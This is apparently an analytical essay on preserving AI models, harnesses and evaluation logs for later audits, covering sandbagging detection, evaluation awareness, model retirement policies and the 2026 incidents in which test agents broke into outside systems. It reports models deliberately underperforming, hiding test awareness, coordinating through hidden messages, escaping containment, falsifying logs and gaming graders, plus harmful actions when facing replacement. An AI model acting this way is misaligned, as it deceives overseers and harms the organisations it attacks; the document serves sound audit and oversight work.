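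Later auditors may also have more time than the original testers did. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### When the model may be holding back

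More attempts and better tools help if the model was trying, but they may not help if it was sandbagging, as OpenAI's o3 planned to do on the physics questions. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes another case, a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail. Both times, its written reasoning revealed the plan.

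*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder case, in which one team of researchers trained models to underperform on purpose and another team, the auditors, tried to identify them. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. Reading transcripts and changing prompts did not expose the sandbagging models. Models trained to imitate the answers of a weaker model were the hardest to catch, which suggests that an auditor could read a complete archive of logs and find nothing wrong.

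Fine-tuning was the promising approach, but only on examples of the kind of task the model was deliberately failing. A single example could be enough. Training the model not to refuse did not work, and neither did training it on other tasks it was already doing honestly. So testing a helpful-only version is probably not an adequate check for sandbagging.

The archive needs to hold more than the model's weights. To re-test a model that may be hiding an ability to write exploits, the auditor needs correct solutions to exploit tasks. Correct solutions to biological weapons tasks are dangerous in themselves, and very few people should have them.

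When training raises an old model's score, it may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Teaching seems unlikely after one example but would be the obvious explanation after ten thousand. To help tell which happened, the auditor could give the same training to a model known to be weak at the task. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them the ability. If the suspect model's score jumps while the other's barely changes, the suspect model was probably holding back.

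An important limitation of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they trained the sandbagging into the models directly. Sandbagging that a model learned during ordinary training might be easier or harder to expose.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is in a test, is related but weaker evidence of a problem. O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. Searching saved logs for remarks like "this looks like a test" would therefore miss nearly all of the cases. However, these percentages don't show that Opus 4.6 performed worse because it recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

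*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. It is too late to change an old checkpoint's training, but that training ended on a known date, so the checkpoint cannot have memorised a test written later. This is an advantage of testing old models with new tasks, as long as the model can't search the web during the test.

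When a released model does something its tests did not predict, the auditor can also use the prompts that users sent. The auditor could give the old model those prompts as ordinary requests, then present the same problems as a test. If the model succeeds much more often with the ordinary requests, the test setting is probably affecting its behaviour.

### How little a string of failures proves

Even an honest model in a good harness can fail every attempt by chance. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is

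p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A tester who sees no success in ten attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26%.

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

Even if the model succeeds only 3% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Generally, n runs without a success can't rule out that a user with n attempts would almost certainly succeed. For abilities where one success does serious harm, the tester needs far more attempts than a plausible attacker would make, or other evidence, such as how close the failed attempts came.

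The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but runs on the same task are not. Suppose 100 failures come from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. The repeats then add no information, and the result rules out only that the model can solve more than 26% of such tasks. Real runs usually fall between full independence and this extreme. One of METR's alternative models assumes a correlation of 0.1 between attempts on the same task. Under that assumption, eight attempts provide about as much information about the average success rate as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or 4.7, independent ones.

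Small samples also make it difficult to show that a new harness is better. Suppose the old model failed all ten attempts in the old harness and succeeded in three of ten in the new one. If the harness made no difference, three successes among the twenty attempts would all occur in the new harness 10.5% of the time. With four successes, the figure is 4.3%. So an auditor could see a model succeed three times at a task it always failed in the original test and still not have good evidence that the new harness was responsible.

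### Telling weak testing from later progress

If an old model succeeds when retested, that does not by itself show that the original testers were negligent. They may have been unlucky. If the model's true success rate was 5%, a competent tester who made ten attempts would have seen no successes 60% of the time, and would have needed 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The method that worked in the retest may not have existed at the time of the original test. An auditor who retests the model after an incident also knows what to look for, while the original testers did not. Naming the right kind of software flaw in the prompt may make a very hard search fairly easy.

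A fairer approach is to run the old model on the same tasks in the original harness, the best harness testers could have obtained at the time, and today's best harness, with enough attempts in each.

| What happens when the auditor runs the old model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It succeeds occasionally in the original harness | The first test had too few attempts |
| It succeeds often in the original harness | The first test's records are wrong, or its setup was different |
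| It succeeds only with methods that were available at the time, or with newer ones | Elicitation was weak |
| It succeeds only with newer methods | Tools improved after the test |
| It fails in all of them | The users had a different model or product, or the tasks don't resemble what they did |

A control run in the original harness is essential, because without it the effect of the new harness can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed. News coverage of Astra made this mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had run in the Provider Adapter harness and Sol in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement on Sol but smaller than the comparison implied.

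It is also informative if the auditor uses the original harness and gets a very different result. Suppose the developer reported no successes in 100 attempts and the auditor gets 40 in 100 with the same checkpoint and code. At a 40% success rate, 100 straight failures would practically never happen, so chance is not a serious explanation. Someone would have to find out whether the original run used a different model or a broken tool, or whether its log was false.

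It is easy to establish which methods were available when Sol was tested, because OpenAI says it was already using retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. The gap between 13.3% and 38.3% therefore did not come from later progress in methods. ARC Prize was not exactly negligent, since it had deliberately chosen a plain harness to compare companies on equal terms and had repeatedly discussed with OpenAI how to test its models. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every API customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not.

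I think that rule is sensible for a leaderboard but bad for a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker has no reason to avoid a harness built for attacking. A developer that wants to know the most its model can do should try several harnesses, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend, and take the best. Picking the highest score biases the result upward, so the developer should then run that harness again with fresh attempts and report the new score.

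The auditor should also check how much of a new harness's success is due to the model. An easy way to do this is to run a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model succeeds as well, the harness probably contains most of the solution, like the one that replays human moves. If a harness was tuned on the incident, the auditor should also test it on similar tasks that its designers have not seen.

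Saved logs can suggest which harness to try, but they may support more than one diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used replays of the games and the models' reasoning to attribute low scores to failures of understanding, such as noticing what an action does without working out the general rule. OpenAI says this analysis inspired it to look at Sol's attempts, where it saw similar confusion and traced much of it to the missing memory. Reading more logs would not have shown how much of the problem the harness caused. To find out, OpenAI had to change the harness and run the model again, which it could do because Sol was its own current model.

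## Which retired models are kept, and who can still reach them

An auditor who investigates an incident a year or two after a release, unlike OpenAI with Sol, will often find that the developer has retired the model and customers can no longer use it. The auditor can then re-test it only if the developer kept the weights and everything needed to run them, and allows the test.

### How a developer retires a model

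Some of the names customers use to choose a hosted model are aliases, which can point to different models over time. Google Cloud automatically points its Gemini aliases to each new stable version. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine providers they examined publish a list of which dated version each alias currently points to. A customer who uses an alias can therefore be moved off the old model before anyone announces its retirement.

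Retiring a dated snapshot is more orderly. The company publishes a shutdown date and emails customers who use the model. It may also close the model to new customers, which Google Cloud does one month before the date. After shutdown, requests normally return an error, but the model host Groq forwards requests for some old Llama versions to newer ones, according to Abraham and Bucknall. This keeps customers' software running, but an auditor re-testing the old model there could get a full set of results from the wrong model.

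A model can disappear from one service and remain on another. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. OpenAI ended API access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025 but kept the model in ChatGPT until June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with 15 days' notice but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). API access matters much more to an auditor, who can paste a few prompts into ChatGPT but needs an API to run a harness that makes 250 attempts at a hacking task.

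A model's shutdown date does not show whether the company keeps its weights. Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which could mean that it deletes them or only that it stops serving them. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it must keep at least some models' weights past that date.

### Notice periods and lifetimes

The lifetimes in this table run from a snapshot's release date, or the date in its name, to its shutdown date. Anthropic's figures cover 11 snapshots from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

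| Company | Minimum notice | Lifetime of a snapshot | Weights in the retirement policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 40 months (GPT-4 of June 2023), 20 (o3), 16 (GPT-5) | No promise |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 12 to 25 months, median 14 | Promise to keep them |
| Google | No fixed period, but an earliest possible date for many models | 12 months (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 16 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | No promise |

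Companies that host other developers' models set their own retirement terms. In 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* promised 60 days' notice before OpenAI's models were retired from its cloud.

Notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots three months later. Neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant. The policy allows faster shutdowns for safety or compliance, but OpenAI gave no reason in its list. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, qualified by a footnote. The current version promises 60 days, and Sonnet 4.5 received 61.

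Preview models can be shut down especially quickly. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro in its API only as a preview and shut it down after 111 days, according to *Gemini deprecations*. OpenAI gave customers 88 days' notice for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, a model for cybersecurity work, though its policy would have allowed two weeks. An evaluator who suspects that earlier tests missed a hacking ability may care most about models like this one.

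These lists also change after publication. Anthropic's entry for the retirement of Claude Opus 3, dated 30 June 2025, now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement, a model that did not exist until 2026. In early 2026, the same entry recommended Opus 4.6. These edits help customers, but an auditor who needs to know what the company announced in 2025 should look for a saved copy.

### What Anthropic promised to keep

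In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, made in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), also covers models deployed "for significant internal use moving forward". Anthropic did not promise to keep serving these models, because the cost of doing so grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

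Anthropic keeps retired models partly for safety reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions when it faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic thinks that handling retirement in ways models find less troubling could reduce this risk. It also wanted to help users who prefer older models, keep research on them possible, and allow for the possibility that models have interests of their own. It did not list audits as a reason. For the same reasons, it interviews each model about its development and use when retiring it, and keeps the transcripts with a report on the deployment.

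The promise covers weights and interviews but not test harnesses, run logs or filter settings. It can also leave out models that evaluators tested, such as the early snapshots that outside testers receive. If one of the top dangerous-capability scores for Claude Opus 4.7 came from a snapshot that Anthropic never released or used much, the company could delete that snapshot without breaking its promise. It is unclear whether the promise covers helpful-only versions, because employees use them for testing but Anthropic doesn't define "significant" use.

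I think the simplest improvement would be for developers to promise to keep every checkpoint that produced a result in a system card. Developers report results for only a few of the many checkpoints they train, so this would add little to the archive. It would also cover models like OpenAI's preview of o3.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights but objected that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes, at least until they are safe to publish. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently confirm that it is keeping the promise, but outsiders could do so with random checks on stored blocks of each file.

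Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in Anthropic's chat service, and others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were especially attached to it, and has not promised the same for other models. Auditors are more likely to want access to models with worrying abilities, which developers have more reason to restrict.

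OpenAI and Google don't mention weights in their retirement policies. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. This informal remark doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping any other model. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Lify asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after retirement and a minimum standard of documentation for each major model, both of which would help an auditor.

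### What outsiders have already lost

The best-known early example is OpenAI's Codex models, which wrote computer code. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut down four of them on 23 March. Academics had published many papers using the most capable one, code-davinci-002, and had three days to run any experiments they wanted to check. After complaints that nobody could reproduce those papers, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers. *Deprecations* also lists a later shutdown date for code-davinci-002, 4 January 2024.

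OpenAI's policy now forbids giving only three days' notice except in an emergency, but longer notice only delays the loss of access. METR had to leave some older models out of its re-estimated time horizons because they were no longer available. OpenAI scheduled gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the most stable snapshot in Ristea and Mavroudis's fingerprint study, for shutdown in October 2026, five months after the study's data collection ended. The released version of o3, which ARC Prize tested, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, together with GPT-5.

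Without API access, a researcher can only re-analyse saved answers from these models. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that retirement cuts researchers off from ongoing and comparative studies. The developer may still have the weights, so a regulator with the power to demand a re-test has a better chance of getting one than a university group.

Some test methods become unavailable before the model is retired. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. After that date, outsiders will need the company's help to check an OpenAI model for sandbagging by fine-tuning it, even if the model is still on sale.

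Evaluation records can also be lost when the product that stores them is retired. OpenAI's Evals platform, where customers store and run tests of its models, became read-only on 31 October 2026 and closes on 30 November. Customers who want to keep their test definitions and results need to copy them elsewhere before then.

### Models with published weights

Retirement matters much less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can keep it. Anyone who doubts the 51.4% that Schnabl and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B can download the model and repeat the test without asking Meta.

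Testers can use published weights to re-examine a developer's result only if the developer tested that same version. Llama 4 Maverick's advertised rating came from a version other than the published one. The same weights can also behave differently on different services. Together AI discloses the number format in which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not. A tester who uses a hosted copy should record the host and, where possible, the number format.

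Since nobody can recall published weights, developers need a private way to preserve exactly the models that an auditor would most want to examine.

### What it takes to run an old model again

Running an old model takes a good deal more than its weights.

| Component | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and a description of the model's structure | Nothing runs |
| Tokenizer | The model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense |
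| Prompt format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins | The model answers, but often worse |
| Serving program and its exact settings | Engineers must rebuild it, and the answers may change |
| Suitable hardware | Engineers must adapt the program to other chips |
| System prompt, tools and reasoning budget | The auditor tests a different product |
| Safety filters | Nobody can re-test a claim that the product refused a request |
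| Sample answers from the original model | Nobody can tell whether the restored model works properly |

The tokenizer converts each word fragment to a number, and the model receives only these numbers. If the archive contains a later tokenizer that numbers every fragment one higher, the model will process every fragment as a different one. This error is obvious, but a wrong prompt format is more dangerous because the model may still write fluent answers while following instructions less reliably.

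Hardware can be an obstacle. Two terabytes of weights, the size assumed earlier for a large model, would fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the conversation. Google also runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, so an outsider with only the weights might have to rewrite the serving program for other hardware. Even after a correct rewrite, rounding differences would probably make long agent runs diverge from the original logs.

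Filters can be models too, as in the two-stage hacking filter for Claude Opus 5. The filter's probe reads Opus 5's internal activity, so it would probably be useless with any other model. The archive also needs the second-stage model's weights, tokenizer and settings.

The interfaces around a model also change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. An old harness that sets the temperature to zero will fail unless someone edits it or it uses an earlier version of the API. When OpenAI retired codex-mini-latest, it also ended support for a tool that let the model run commands on the user's computer, because no other model could use that version of the tool. OpenAI is closing the service that stores reusable prompts on 30 November 2026. A harness that refers to such a prompt by its identifier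 will stop working unless its owner has saved the full text.

Faults like these usually make an old model look weaker than it was. If a restored checkpoint can't write a working exploit, the original test may have been right, or the restoration may have broken something. To tell which, the auditor should first repeat tasks that the model originally passed. If the 250 attempts in the Firefox test were independent, two runs of Opus 5 under the same conditions would differ by more than about 22 full exploits only 5% of the time. A restored model that produced 60 full exploits, against the original 131, would therefore need repair before anyone drew conclusions from its failures. Comparing its answers with a saved set from the original would catch smaller faults.

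A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested occasionally restarting old models for the models' own sake, and expected this to be cheap unless the software they depend on was hard to install. Restarts would also help auditors. A developer that restarted each archived model once a year and ran its sample prompts would find a missing tokenizer or an unsupported program before an incident, while the engineers who built the system could still fix it.

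## What saved logs revealed after the incidents of 2026

Old run logs are easier to reopen than old models because reading a log requires no special chips, tokenizer or serving program. In the summer of 2026, several developers urgently needed to reopen theirs because AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were undergoing. These were containment failures, which are a different problem from a released model having an ability that its tests missed. They are still the best evidence so far of how useful an archive is, because investigators had to go back to runs that nobody had read properly to work out what the models had done.

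As far as anyone has reported, routine log review uncovered none of the break-ins described here. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its archive on 23 July. Anthropic found three break-ins and on 27 July told Irregular, the outside company that had provided the test environments. Irregular told the other affected developers in late July, which is probably how Google learned of its own case. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept reading its older records and found a break-in at an Australian government health portal.

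### The records behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. The test used tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

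Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research later studied the records at OpenAI's offices as outside researchers. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI still had the run logs, including the models' written reasoning, and messages that the agents had left in the cache of a software store its test machines used. On 20 July OpenAI copied that part of the cache, which held about 20 million files and directories. Some 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files, which the researchers pieced together into more than 70,000 items. The messages were not in any log, and a rule about keeping run logs would not have covered any of the cached material.

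The saved records changed the public account of the attack. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described the agents as breaking into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers, which was the common understanding at the time. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found a different main motive. Many agents could already produce the expected answer, but they believed that the scoring program would read their logs and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's own records could not have settled this, because a break-in looks much the same from the victim's side whatever the motive.

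The agents were wrong about the scoring program. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its answer, so an agent that passed might have cheated. A failure might not mean much either, because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. No one could have learned about either problem from the pass rate alone.

The messages also contained evidence of an ability that ExploitGym did not measure, because it scores each agent separately. By dividing up the work, the group reached several milestones. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached them, even with much more time, but caution that confirming this would take new experiments. This is the closest these incidents come to showing a capability that a score missed and the saved records revealed.

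### What the investigators could and could not see

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope.

The outsiders first had about 285 logs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 logs that it had found with a simple text search for the message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 logs, so the second search added roughly a thousand. Pointing out the gaps improved the evidence, which is a good argument for inviting outsiders while the developer can still collect more logs.

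They also checked how complete the final set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the logs for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the logs held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is like comparing a harness's log with a second log kept outside it, except that here the second log existed by accident.

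Several things could not be reconstructed:

- The logs gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for each action. OpenAI said it could not recover those times with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times.
- When a test machine reset, it wiped the latest part of the agent's log. Most of the logs lacked a small amount of activity.
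- By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.
- Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why.

At least 96 of the logs, about 7%, contained a more troubling fault. The agents had learned to make a log record one command while the machine ran another. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial. In the experiments described earlier, researchers rigged the harness to write false logs, but here the models under test falsified the logs without the developer's involvement. A more thorough forgery might leave no trace in the log, though Wijk and colleagues would then have expected to find some half-successful attempts, and they found none.

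Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol's safety filters interfered with the work until OpenAI let the researchers use it without them. Sol also made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs, and described one agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and the researchers admit that they could not be sure of catching it if it lied. A regulator that seized the same logs without the developer's help would need its own capable model, without filters, to learn much from them.

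They also could not test the internal model, which they mainly suspected. OpenAI told them that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. If OpenAI still has the encrypted weights, someone could later put the model back into the same situation and see what it does, but nobody outside the company has been able to do this.

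The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would need different records, namely training logs, the rewards given, and checkpoints from before and after those runs. OpenAI evidently had some of these, because its technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check it. OpenAI used an outside adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate its findings.

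OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the researchers published. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report contained over a hundred. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that some of their wording was influenced by an awareness that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

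### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a much quicker search. The company collected the 141,006 hacking-test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began reading them on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them.

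The search took only two days, partly because it addressed a narrow question and all the logs were available. That makes the delay harder to excuse, since the evidence had been in the archive for about three months. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring them during the tests would have helped.

With the saved reasoning, Anthropic could distinguish three cases that would have looked alike to the victims. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. An auditor would judge these cases very differently, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acted.

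This is also Anthropic's reading of its own logs, and its conclusion was fairly comfortable for the company, that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted log within a week and held back the rest to protect the victims. It was also discussing a review in which METR would see every log and could query the models, wider access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described that review as a plan.

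The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so keeping a sample of logs would not have been enough. If Anthropic had saved a random tenth of the logs, the chance of having at least one of the six relevant logs would have been 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. One incident involved four runs and the other two involved one each, so the chance of having evidence of all three would have been (1 − 0.9^4) × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.3%.

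Even when an archive is complete, a search of it can miss incidents. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If that incident happened before late July, either the first search missed it or the 141,006 runs searched did not include it.

### Google's account without a record

In a test that Irregular ran in May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Google said that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage, and that the company had not needed to announce the matter because its safeguards had worked.

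Outsiders have only press statements, and the press accounts do not fully agree. ETV Bharat reports one case in which Gemini guessed a password and two in which it found login details in public records. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* lists four cases for the three companies: one of mistaken identity, one involving a password and two involving found credentials. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* treats the mistaken identity and the password as one case, which brings the total to three. A redacted log would have settled the count and let readers judge whether the model stopped because it recognised a real company or for some other reason.

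### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. Agency staff first saw the email the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of a public inbox.

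OpenAI's records were detailed enough for it to tell the agency that the model had read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file, and it offered to supply supporting evidence. It also said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but that finding is only as reliable as its logs. The victim's own records would normally provide a check, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. Hugging Face was in a much better position because it could reconstruct 17,613 of the agents' actions for its own timeline, as Dubach relays on his blog. Both its account and OpenAI's logs put the end of the access on 13 July.

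At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have become known without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that waiting had been a mistake. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

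### How long the evidence had to wait

The table orders the cases by delay. For Hugging Face, the discovery date is the day OpenAI copied the message board, because the company must have suspected its own agents by then.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay | When the victim heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | By 20 July | Up to 9 days | Noticed the attack itself; OpenAI came forward on 21 July |
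| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 10 September, after 83 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Up to 7 to 13 weeks | Google says it told them; press accounts give no date |
| Anthropic, earliest of three | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 27 July for those it could reach |

A developer that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have had evidence of the Hugging Face attack and probably of no other incident. With a 90-day limit, Anthropic would have lost any run from before 25 April. A six-month limit would have preserved the logs for every case in the table.

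Adopting six months on that basis would be a mistake, however, because the delays depend mostly on when Hugging Face happened to notice an attack, which started the searches. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing until December, Anthropic's delay might have been eight months. OpenAI has since gone back further. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review covers tests from November 2025 onwards, so the oldest records were about eleven months old by the October hearing.

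The wait could be even longer for a capability that surfaces after release. The Anthropic snapshots discussed in the previous section were on sale for a median of 14 months, and users may discover an ability in the final month. It would make more sense to start the retention period when the developer withdraws the model than when it runs the test. Models with published weights are never withdrawn in this sense, so the developer would have to keep their test logs indefinitely.

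OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 GPUs, at more than US$500,000 a day. Storing that much data would cost about US$500,000 a month at an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte per month, so reading the archive costs roughly thirty times as much per day as keeping it. Most of the data may concern training rather than capability tests. OpenAI is searching for signs such as password use and unauthorised access to websites, working back through the records "month by month", according to its blog post quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

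Good records did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, about six weeks before the ExploitGym runs began, an OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet. The evaluation went ahead despite an alert in June. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using the software store to communicate in May and causing an outage there in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

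### Searching old tests for cheating

The incidents concerned what models did to outsiders, but testers can also use stored logs to correct scores. As mentioned earlier, Hamin and Edelman used AI to search old logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for cheating. They count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, regardless of the model's intentions or whether the prompt forbade the trick.

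The cases are sorted into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The shares below are lower bounds, calculated over all logs, including failed attempts.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Logs in which cheating produced the success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searching the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
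| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Looking up or installing newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Disabling checks so that tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these shares are tiny, and correcting for them would barely change a score. The last, 4.8%, is more serious than it looks because it is a share of all attempts, including failures. If a model had succeeded in 20% of its attempts, this cheating would account for nearly a quarter of its successes. Correcting for it would move the model from above to below a developer's danger threshold of 18%.

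NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes similar problems found by other evaluators. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed agents searching a project's history for code from later versions. Reading the logs was enough to find the cheating in these cases, but Scale AI had to run the models again to measure how much the cheating had helped.

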